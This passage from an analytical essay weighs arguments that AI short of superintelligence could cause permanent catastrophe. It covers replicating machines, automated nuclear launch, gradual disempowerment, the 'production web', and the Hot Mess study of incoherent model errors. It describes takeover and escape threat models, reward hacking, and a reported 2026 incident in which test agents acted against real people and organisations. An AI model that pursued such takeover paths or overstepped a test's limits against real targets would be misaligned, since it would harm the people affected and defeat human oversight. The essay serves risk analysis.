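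Hitler was not superintelligent, so the precedent supports the claim that superintelligence is unnecessary. But he had general intelligence and the help of a party, a police force and an army, so the precedent doesn't show that a narrow system could do what he did. It also doesn't show that anyone with his intelligence and support would be unstoppable, because an alliance of other countries eventually defeated him.

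A narrow system could have some of the abilities needed to become impossible to stop. A program that tries thousands of messages and keeps the ones people respond to might become very persuasive without understanding politics. Keeping every government divided is much harder, because the system would have to work out what each government wanted and would do next, even in new situations.

Social manipulation also fits the definition of prepotence awkwardly. An AI whose only power was people's cooperation would lose that power if everyone agreed to stop cooperating and kept to the agreement. Critch answers that everybody could want the AI to stop and still be unable to coordinate for long enough. That is plausible, but the AI's power would then depend on continually outmaneuvering people, which again takes broad knowledge.

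### Replication and the virus comparison

Fast replication seems to require the least intelligence. A system could copy itself and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for people to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare such a system to a virus that takes apart a large organism's cells to make more copies of itself, killing the organism as a side effect. The virus doesn't have to be more intelligent than its host, because it only has to solve what they call "a domain-specific problem", getting past the immune system.

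The comparison shows that something with no intelligence can destroy something highly intelligent. Software can also spread fast without intelligence. In January 2003, a 376-byte computer worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes.

Whether people can stop self-copying machines depends on how fast the machines multiply compared with how fast people respond. Suppose the machines double in number every day, and people first notice them when they cover a millionth of the world's land, an area about the size of Liechtenstein. Twenty days later, the machines would cover all of it. If they doubled once a year, people would have 20 years to find a weakness.

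But viruses evolved the ability to get past immune systems through an immensely long process of trial and error, in which nearly all variants failed. A new kind of machine would have no such history, so somebody would have to design it to gather energy and materials in many environments and to keep working while people attacked it. If only a very capable AI could produce that design, the catastrophe would still depend on intelligence, even though the machine itself had none. Critch finds replication less plausible than technological autonomy, and suggests that replication may depend on what nanotechnology makes possible.

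Hosts also adapt. An immune system can learn to recognise a virus during a single infection, and a population can become resistant over generations. Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, and at first the virus killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, milder strains were common, partly because a rabbit that survives longer has more time to pass the virus on. Later generations were also more resistant.

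The comparison is with one organism, but humanity is a species, and diseases rarely wipe out a species. A fungal disease has probably driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction, but amphibians can't identify a fungus or deliberately avoid infected ponds. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million, including people who had isolated themselves to avoid it.

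The virus comparison understates the danger of replicating machines in one respect. A virus needs living hosts, so it spreads less well if it kills them too quickly. A machine that ran on sunlight and minerals wouldn't need people, so milder versions of it would have no advantage.

A replicator would still be easier to fight than a superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would prepare for a shutdown in advance. A simple replicator would have only the defences that someone had built in or that had evolved. If its copies were identical, a method that destroyed one would probably work on all of them, as long as people could apply it faster than the machines multiplied.

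### Would an unstoppable system be deadly?

Critch and Krueger's human fragility argument is a reason to expect that an unstoppable change to the Earth would be bad for people, though in principle it could be good. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and temperatures, air pressure and radiation within certain limits, whereas machines can already operate under the sea, in space and on Mars. Most possible future states of the Earth would kill everyone, so a prepotent AI that nobody had tried to make safe would probably bring about one of them.

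An unstoppable change can be likely to kill people even if each way it could do so is unlikely. Suppose survival depends on 50 conditions, and the change has a 2% chance of ruining each one, independently of the others. The chance that it ruins at least one is about 64%.

The argument depends on which prepotent systems people would build. Critch and Krueger compare an "arbitrarily generated" system to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But companies build products for people to use and would abandon one that harmed its testers, so their systems wouldn't be arbitrary. Critch and Krueger recognise this and treat the system as a draw from a distribution that depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. They don't estimate how much effort would be enough.

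Ordinary product development mainly removes dangers that appear early and close to the product. Customers have chosen engines for their power, price and reliability for two centuries, but that did not stop the engines from warming the climate. The proxy theorems suggest that some choices could be worse than random, since a strong optimiser depletes whatever its objective omits if that frees resources. However, humanity's changes to the Earth are as large as the definition requires, and the planet has remained habitable. But people made those changes themselves and could change what they were doing when it harmed them.

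In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said he thought almost any prepotent AI people could conceivably make would be fatal, but he allowed that he might be confused and that making a safe one might turn out to be easy. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take the risk when people could build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent.

One reason is that developers may not know what they have built. A system could become prepotent after release, or already be prepotent without its developers noticing. Their safety work would then rest on false assumptions. This can happen without the system planning any deception. If developers discard every version that shows a dangerous ability in tests, some of the versions they keep may have dangerous abilities that the tests missed.

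The fragility argument applies to systems with or without intelligence, and a lack of intelligence could make things worse. A superintelligence might understand what people need to survive and keep the Earth habitable if it had a reason to. A mindless replicator could keep it habitable only by luck or because of its design. But the argument assumes that the system is unstoppable, so it isn't evidence that a system without general intelligence could become unstoppable.

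### When people or weapons supply the power

An AI system might contribute to a catastrophe without being prepotent if people or weapons supply the destructive power. *ARCHES* sets aside dangerous technologies that people develop with AI's help and treats them as a separate risk. The AI that helps develop them could be very narrow.

One example is a scientific model that predicts how toxic a substance will be. It can help chemists discard harmful drug candidates, but a malicious person could use the same predictions to look for harmful substances. The model would need no goals and no knowledge of people. The person would supply the intention and find a way to make and release the substance. The model would be easy to switch off, but doing so after the release would not stop the substance from causing harm.

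Automation in nuclear command is a simpler case, because the weapons already exist. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported sunlight reflecting off clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false. A program that automatically launched missiles on such a warning could have started a nuclear war even if it were no more intelligent than the warning system. As with Wiener's learning machine, its power would have come entirely from the warheads and the people who gave it authority over them.

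RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and human oversight limits the risk. The conclusion is reassuring only while those restraints remain, and automating the decision to launch would remove the oversight and leave leaders less time to manage a crisis.

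For the Scientific American article, Vermeer and two colleagues examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They judged that some people would most likely survive even if all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads were fired, because humans are so numerous and widely scattered. They thought an engineered disease could plausibly cause extinction, but that this would be very difficult to achieve because isolated communities would have to die too.

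Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of causing it, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. A misused scientific model has none of these, and an automated launch system has at most control of the physical systems. People misusing a model might have the objective and be able to hide what they were doing, but they would probably struggle to continue after society collapsed because they would be dying too.

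Vermeer also writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which seems too strong. In the climate scenario, an AI evades international monitoring to produce very powerful greenhouse gases. A self-expanding industry that nobody could stop might release such gases as a by-product, with no objective of killing anyone. Vermeer's conclusion holds as long as people can shut factories down, but it doesn't settle what would happen if they couldn't.

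The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI wouldn't need one decisive weapon, because it could take as long as necessary once people had permanently lost control. This is a good objection to studying weapons one at a time, but it weakens the case that a narrow system could become impossible to stop. To keep control for centuries, an AI would have to deal with every new form of resistance people invented.

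### From serious harm to a permanent one

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis from October, examines which safeguards would have to fail before AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It covers extinction, the permanent loss of human influence over the future, and a collapse of civilisation that survivors can never reverse.

They argue that AI doesn't need superintelligence to create systemic risk, the risk of failures that spread through the systems society depends on. A narrow ability can matter a great deal if the system controls something important, and copies of one model can make the same mistake in many places at once. They list capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence as things to examine in a system that acts on its own. Unlike Carlsmith's conditions, these don't all have to be present, because a single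 action could be enough and a harmful user could supply what the system lacks.

They also explain why an off switch may fail even if the AI doesn't resist. The switch works if people notice the danger in time, can find the parts responsible, and can stop them without causing something worse. If other software has already acted on a system's output, stopping that system may not stop the wider process. If a hospital can't run its wards without a system, its managers may have the authority to switch it off but no acceptable way to do so. None of these difficulties depends on how intelligent the system is.

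Sienicki and Sienicki are clear, however, that this doesn't show that current or moderately capable systems could cause an existential outcome. Someone who claims that they could must explain how the harm would spread, why people would fail to stop it, and why the survivors could never recover. They separate some of these questions with a formula:

chance of a catastrophe that ends in a permanent outcome = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

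Here Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if a civilisation-scale catastrophe occurs. They don't estimate Q or the chance of such a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% and Q were 99%, the chance of a permanent outcome would be 0.1%. If Q were 90%, it would be 1%. Evidence that AI could cause a blackout or a war is relevant to the chance of a catastrophe, but it may be of very little use for estimating Q.

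The paper is a conceptual analysis without new experiments, but its standard of proof is fair, and it applies the same standard to superintelligence. Even very high intelligence doesn't establish an existential danger without an account of how the system would gain influence and why safeguards would fail. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI intelligence, so that account may differ from one level to the next.

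An automated nuclear launch program could cause a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, but it could not stop the survivors from rebuilding. A self-copying machine might be able to, but nobody has shown how to build one without a far more capable designer. The formula also leaves out permanent outcomes that don't begin with a catastrophe. People could gradually lose their influence by handing decisions to systems that worked well enough that nobody wanted to stop them.

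## Could many limited AI systems together cause lasting harm to a whole society?

A single AI system with limited abilities would be unlikely to do permanent damage while people were trying to stop it. Many such systems together might, because the harm would come in small amounts from many places and switching one system off would not end it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this accumulative risk. She contrasts it with decisive risk, in which one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning the world into paperclips, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken a society over the years "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

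### How small harms could add up

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the process in four stages. It starts with a local fault, such as a bug in one AI model. The fault spreads to whatever depends on that model. The effects then grow, either because other systems build on the false output or because an effect feeds back into its source. Finally, the society reaches a threshold where a small disturbance changes it suddenly.

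A small rise in the number of further failures that each failure causes can greatly increase the total. Suppose each failure causes, on average, half a further failure. One initial failure then leads to two in total, because 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2. In general, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If r rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the total rises from 2 to 5, which a busy government might not notice. If r then rises to 0.99, the total rises to 100. Once r reaches 1, failures can go on spreading until little is left to fail. Losing spare staff, back-up suppliers or public trust could each raise r slightly, so a shock that a society once absorbed might later bring it down.

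Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made sensible public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals exploit insecure household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts can't restore order or work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

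No AI system in the story could have done all this alone. But the trigger is an attack that blacks out three continents, which would put even a healthy society in serious trouble. Her hypothesis needs only a modest shock, so a storm or a bank failure would have made a better example. The AI in the story isn't very limited either. It maintains and improves itself, which is why new jobs never replaced the old ones.

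### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Simpler programs can also set off this kind of growth. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, presents scenarios about welfare payments and a smart grid, an electricity network whose computers continually adjust supply and demand. In the grid scenario, software agents run household batteries, heating and solar panels, pool the spare power of many homes, and trade it.

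One danger is herding. Several trading agents read a forecast as a reason to buy, and the price rises. Agents that follow trends see the rise and buy too. The trade press reports the rise, which brings in more buyers. Eventually the price has little to do with the cost of generating electricity, and it may crash, as share prices did in 2010. The study uses good news about renewable energy as the trigger, which is odd because such news ought to make electricity cheaper. A forecast of cold weather would work better.

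AI agents that set prices can also collude without any agreement. If one company's agent raises its price a little, a competitor's agent may learn that it earns more by following than by undercutting, so both keep the higher price. Customers then pay roughly what they would if the companies had illegally fixed prices. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of electric-car charging companies in which learning algorithms showed moderate collusion of this kind.

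Herding and collusion would make electricity expensive, but many simple systems could also cause a blackout by reacting at the same time. Suppose a million homes have batteries that start charging at 5 kilowatts as soon as the price falls below the same level. Demand would jump by 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, while the grid of continental Europe keeps about 3 gigawatts of its fastest reserve for sudden imbalances. Each battery would be working as intended, with no more intelligence than a thermostat. Engineers could prevent the jump by making each battery wait a random number of minutes before charging, but they would have to anticipate the problem, and testing one battery wouldn't reveal it.

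The experiments that Darius and colleagues review are better evidence than the smart-grid scenario, which is hypothetical. In one, groups of AI models managed a shared resource that would run out if they took too much. Out of 15 models, only the most advanced ever sustained the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. These models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But the weaker models did worse, which is the opposite of what you would expect if only intelligence were dangerous.

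A blackout rarely lasts more than a few days. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a narrow system that could do longer-lasting harm. Employers use a free program to predict whether job applicants are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, so more of them steal to get by. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people. When people discuss some of these arrests on social media, the program learns that the people arrested are likely to be arrested again, which makes it even harder for them to find work. Such a program could keep part of a population poor for a generation, although the rest of society would carry on and could still decide to ban it.

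### AI as a risk factor

AI could also contribute to a permanent catastrophe by making another danger worse. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead countries to use or develop weapons of mass destruction.

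Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways the AI of 2022 could increase risk. An AI arms race could make countries less willing to cooperate and more likely to neglect safety. Technology companies have become powerful enough to resist governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make them pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. AI surveillance also gives governments more power over their citizens.

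A risk factor can matter a lot. If the chance of a civilisation-ending war this century were 2% and an AI arms race raised it to 3%, AI would account for a third of the risk even if no AI system fired a weapon. The claim that AI is a risk factor is the easiest in this debate to defend, but also one of the weakest, because someone who holds the intelligence view can accept that AI makes a war more likely when the war itself would cause the deaths. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also leave out most of AI's benefits, so they don't show that AI raises the total risk. Better detection of new diseases, for instance, might lower it.

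### When institutions stop needing people

A society could suffer lasting harm without collapsing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which the economy and the state keep working but people gradually lose influence over them.

Their argument begins with why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't run without people. A company has to offer conditions that workers will accept. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't ignore all of them for long. Songs and ideas spread only if people like them enough to pass them on.

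AI that replaces human labour and judgement makes institutions less dependent on people. This can also weaken people's deliberate influence, because a government that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to respect their votes. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as making addictive products, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Losing influence over one part of society also weakens people's influence over the others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to shape the laws that might have protected them.

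The closest existing cases are rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes. Many of them pay little attention to what their citizens want. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. That suggests good institutions can survive when a government depends less on ordinary taxpayers, although Norway still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals, schools and army.

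For people to become unnecessary, AI would have to do nearly everything they do. If software did 95% of the work at a port, the people who did the other 5% could still shut the port down by going on strike. So Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outdo human experts in many connected fields. In its full form, their argument requires something close to general intelligence, in one system or spread across many, but it doesn't require superintelligence or power-seeking AI.

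Some ties could break earlier. A ruler with automated surveillance and armed drones might not need loyal soldiers, and both technologies could be fairly narrow. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. By its account, quite primitive recommendation algorithms radicalised politics and eroded trust in institutions within a decade. But Darius and colleagues describe an experiment in which a social network of only AI agents developed echo chambers without a recommendation algorithm. Social networks may therefore cause the harms blamed on these algorithms even without them, although the agents might have copied human quarrels from the writing they were trained on.

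*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, points out that workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are cheaper, they may win even if their work reflects human values less well. For example, a newspaper whose reporters let an assistant choose the angle of every story could drive a newspaper whose reporters chose for themselves out of business. This requires much less capable AI than replacing the reporters would, but the reporters would still be there and could change how they worked.

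### The production web

Critch, who co-wrote the definition of prepotent AI, has described how such a process could end in extinction. He first told the story of the "production web" in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The later version by Critch and Russell goes like this:

1. Software companies sell assistants that recommend profitable business decisions. Managers find that the assistants can run their staff for them. One company then builds an assistant that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software.
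2. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Goods get cheaper, most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments, and life improves in almost every country.
3. Companies that insist on keeping people fall behind. Automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they can agree faster.
4. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing begin to supply each other with everything they need. Together they form the production web, which can run without any outside help.
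5. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content.
6. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people can't live without but machines can.
7. At best, people shut the web down and face decades of hardship, possibly with famine. At worst, they fight a war against the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

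Nobody in the story wants this to happen. The companies pursue a mix of profit, size, market share and status, goals their software learned by imitating business leaders. In Critch's other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, and the ending is the same. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, if one company slowed down, its competitors would take its business, so fixing or closing a single company wouldn't be enough.

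The weakest part of the story is the change from helping people to harming them. If a company's software did what its board wanted, a board whose members were running out of water would tell it to stop. Every board may have given up checking because companies that paused for approval lost business, but restraint doesn't always put a company so far behind. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends some of its profits on people's needs and grows by 9%. After 50 years, the second company is still 63% as big as the first. If the growth rates were 100% and 90%, it would be only 8% as big. Competition would drive out companies that look after people only if growth were extremely fast or looking after people were very expensive.

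The story also relies on some ordinary misalignment, since the companies' software ends up with objectives that are bad for people. It still involves general intelligence, because the software and robots can together do almost any human job.

### Would people notice and stop it?

Slow harm gives people time to react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for considering only feedback that makes things worse. In the arithmetic above, they describe what raises r but leave out what people do to lower it. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to develop differently, because the European Union, China and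 the United States have such different institutions.

This is a good criticism of the scenarios, but it isn't very reassuring. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Critch and Russell mention the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. A strike also works only because the employer needs the strikers. The writers had power in 2023 because studios couldn't make programmes without them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that kind of dependence. Much therefore depends on whether people push back while they are still needed.

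Resistance can also make things worse. Jedlička thinks society could split into "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", and that some of the most serious disruption could come from people's expectation of very advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which surveillance provokes resistance, which provokes more surveillance.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models both the forces that weaken human control and those that preserve it. Without shared ways to check AI's work and proper liability for its mistakes, the market drifts towards what the paper calls a "Hollow Economy", with enormous measured output and little human control. But people can counter the drift, for example by using AI-generated exercises to practise skills they once learned in junior jobs. In this model, bad institutions are likely to lead to disempowerment, and better ones can prevent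 it.

### Would the harm be permanent?

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to Covid-19, which started in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is a reason to think a collapse could become global, but not that people could never recover from it. Most of the economies that Covid disrupted were growing again within a year or two. Grey and Segerie (2025) take society-wide risks from AI seriously in their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, but still consider an irrecoverable collapse extremely unlikely.

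A collapse would probably also stop the AI systems that helped cause it, since data centres need electricity. Survivors would face terrible conditions, but no AI would be working against their recovery. Gradual disempowerment is more likely to last, because the AI systems would keep running and people would have to win back control of a working economy. But only very capable AI could run that economy without people. The less intelligent the AI in these scenarios is, the harder it is to see why the harm would be permanent.

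### What would count against these accounts?

Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful for prediction. She calls the complexity an advantage because it makes the model more realistic, and she recommends monitoring and computer simulations. But even if the model is realistic, it is hard to test. Her sketch of accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries and gives no timescale, so neither a good decade nor a bad one would contradict it.

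If AI is wearing down a society's resilience, as she hypothesizes, then shocks of a similar size should do more damage, or take longer to repair, as AI spreads. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly early and late adopters of AI recover from power cuts, bank failures and cyberattacks. If the early adopters recovered just as well after ten years of heavy use, that would count strongly against the hypothesis.

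Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy. Suppose AI came to do half the paid work in some country, while ordinary people's incomes kept pace with output and laws followed public opinion as closely as before. That would weaken their argument. They could reply that these links break only when AI does almost all the work, but then the warning signs they want to track might come too late to help.

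Critch's production web scenario includes a more definite prediction, that companies run by people will lose to automated ones. The pressure to automate would be weaker than he assumes if firms that required human approval for major decisions kept prospering against automated competitors, perhaps because customers trusted them more or because the competitors made expensive mistakes. More trade between automated companies wouldn't confirm his story, since steelmakers already sell mostly to other businesses. It would be worrying if less and less of what the automated companies made ever reached people.

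## Do current AI systems fail by pursuing wrong goals or by behaving inconsistently?

It could take decades to learn whether automated companies would stop serving people, but AI models already fail every day, and researchers can study how. How they fail is evidence about both views, because an AI that made a different mistake on each attempt could still wreck a power station but would struggle to sustain a long campaign against people.

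Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in a blog post that most work on misalignment assumes a superintelligence would be "supercoherent", meaning that everything it did would serve one goal. But people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, change their minds and undermine their own plans. He called people "a hot mess" and asked whether more intelligent things generally behave less coherently.

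He tested this with a survey of 15 people who didn't know his hypothesis. Four listed a total of 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked these by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fitted a single, consistent set of goals. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

This is weak evidence, since the survey measured only the impressions of 11 judges. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, also pointed out that the survey question did not separate having a simple goal from pursuing goals efficiently. For example, Google has thousands of goals and so looks messier than a thermostat, which consistently pursues one, but Google may still pursue its goals well.

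### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team, which worked through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

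Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers spread around their own average. The team's main measure, error incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the right answer is 0 and three models each answer four times:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
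| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The first two models are equally wrong. The first always errs in the same direction, as a model with the wrong goal might, while the second's errors have no consistent direction.

### What the Hot Mess study found

In the summer of 2025, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All of them can write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks included answering graduate-level science and general knowledge questions, fixing 500 real software problems, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models generally made at least 30 attempts at each task.

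The most robust finding was that errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Hard questions might explain this by producing both longer reasoning and more inconsistent answers, so the team also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

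Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall, and their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Incoherence here is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model improves. For example, a small model might have an error of 50, with 30 from bias and 20 from variance, while a large one has an error of 10, with 2 from bias and 8 from variance. Incoherence then doubles from 40% to 80%, even though variance has fallen by more than half.

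Giving models a larger reasoning budget and averaging several answers both made their errors more coherent. The larger budget helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the rise in incoherence when a model reasoned for longer than usual. Averaging helped far more. The team collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected in theory, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias didn't change. If an error is one part bias and three parts variance, averaging three answers lowers its incoherence from 75% to 50%, and averaging 30 lowers it to 9%. But this is rarely possible for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

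### Training a model to be an optimiser

The team also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser. The task was like walking to the lowest point of a long, narrow valley, but in four dimensions. A simple program took fixed-length steps downhill from 20,000 starting points, and the models learned to predict each step. The models then had to descend on their own from new starting points, taking 2,048 steps.

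Larger models finished closer to the bottom, but as model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. If larger systems develop the same way, their remaining errors will come mostly from unreliability.

The experiment is less convincing than it sounds, because the models always took the step they rated most likely. A model that started twice from the same place would have finished in the same place, so the variance must have come from the different starting points. A model that always stops one unit short of the bottom, for example, would finish to the left or right of it depending on where it started. It would score as completely incoherent even though it makes the same mistake every time.

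### Why the team expects accidents

Hägele and colleagues think future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI persistently pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. In their summary for Anthropic's website, they imagine an AI that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

One of their reasons is that a language model isn't naturally an optimiser. It produces one word or action after another, and developers have to train it to make steady progress towards a goal. This is true, but AI companies are putting enormous effort into that training. The other is that random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them.

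Systematic errors also build up, and can do so faster than random ones. Suppose each step of a task pushes the result 0.1 units in the same direction and adds a random error with a variance of 1. After 10 steps, bias² is 1 and the variance is 10, so incoherence is 91%. After 1,000 steps, bias² is 10,000 and the variance is 1,000, so incoherence is 9%. Which kind of error dominates a very long task therefore depends on whether a model's small biases persist from step to step. The team's software tasks stopped after 250 messages, which may be too few to show which kind dominates.

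The study's results are also no reason to worry less about goals that developers choose badly. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from the goal it was trained on and that goal's departure from what the developers wanted. They expect variance and the first kind of bias to shrink as models improve, and they worry that the second kind would then make up most of the error. Their tests contained almost none of the second kind, because the right answer to a science question is what the developers want. Wiener's bottle factory, which has a badly chosen goal, would have an error incoherence of zero because it makes too many bottles every time.

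They therefore want relatively more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Their results count against the idea that an AI will steadily pursue a goal nobody gave it, but not against the idea that a proxy objective can do great damage.

### Objections to the study

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by LessWrong user RobertM, argues that the study defines "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense and then draws conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. By the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. The definition also makes a model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance almost completely incoherent, even though it hardly ever goes wrong.

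In a reply below the post, a member of the team agreed that the word had confused people and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The team then revised its summary but defended the research. It argued that companies work hard to reduce their models' overall error but hardly try to change the balance between bias and variance, so that balance could stay much the same in stronger models. The team also expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments.

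*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the main finding. A long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, so answers might vary more after longer reasoning, whoever is answering. If so, the finding mostly reflects the questions rather than the models. This is a good objection to the team's explanation but a weaker one to its forecast, because long problems would make future models' answers vary too.

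The study's measure also doesn't distinguish between failures with different causes. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes customers' records. It may have lost track of an instruction it read hours earlier, or it may never have checked whether the records were real. It may also have had all the facts and still prioritized finishing the job. Repeating the instruction just before the deletion would help with the first cause, and requiring a check would help with the second. Neither would necessarily help with the third, which most resembles a wrong goal.

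Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias and variance can be calculated only for tasks with known answers. Kinne (2026) argues in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that this makes the study a poor basis for regulation. A model could give consistent answers and pass its routine checks while those answers drifted further from the truth. For example, a medical model might keep recommending a dose that doctors had since found too high. Kinne has a commercial interest in this problem as the founder of VeracIQ, a patent-pending method for detecting such drift.

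Kinne presents drift as a third type of failure, between inconsistency and a wrong goal, but it would count as bias if someone compared the model's answers with the current evidence. Kinne's practical point is still good, because often nobody makes that comparison. The evidence from medicine is less helpful. In a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices, 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices that hadn't gone through clinical trials were overrepresented among those recalled. This suggests that many of the recalled devices were faulty from the start rather than that they drifted.

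Advanced AI may be unsafe even if it is incoherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports that Sohl-Dickstein suggests a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By this estimate, an AI with ten times a person's ability that applied 30% of it coherently would be more than three times as effective as a person who applied 90% of theirs.

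### The July 2026 incident

The models in the Hot Mess study are now more than a year old, and a newer one has since failed in a way that looked far from random. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge in which seven models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute later found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those ten, out of its 43 runs.

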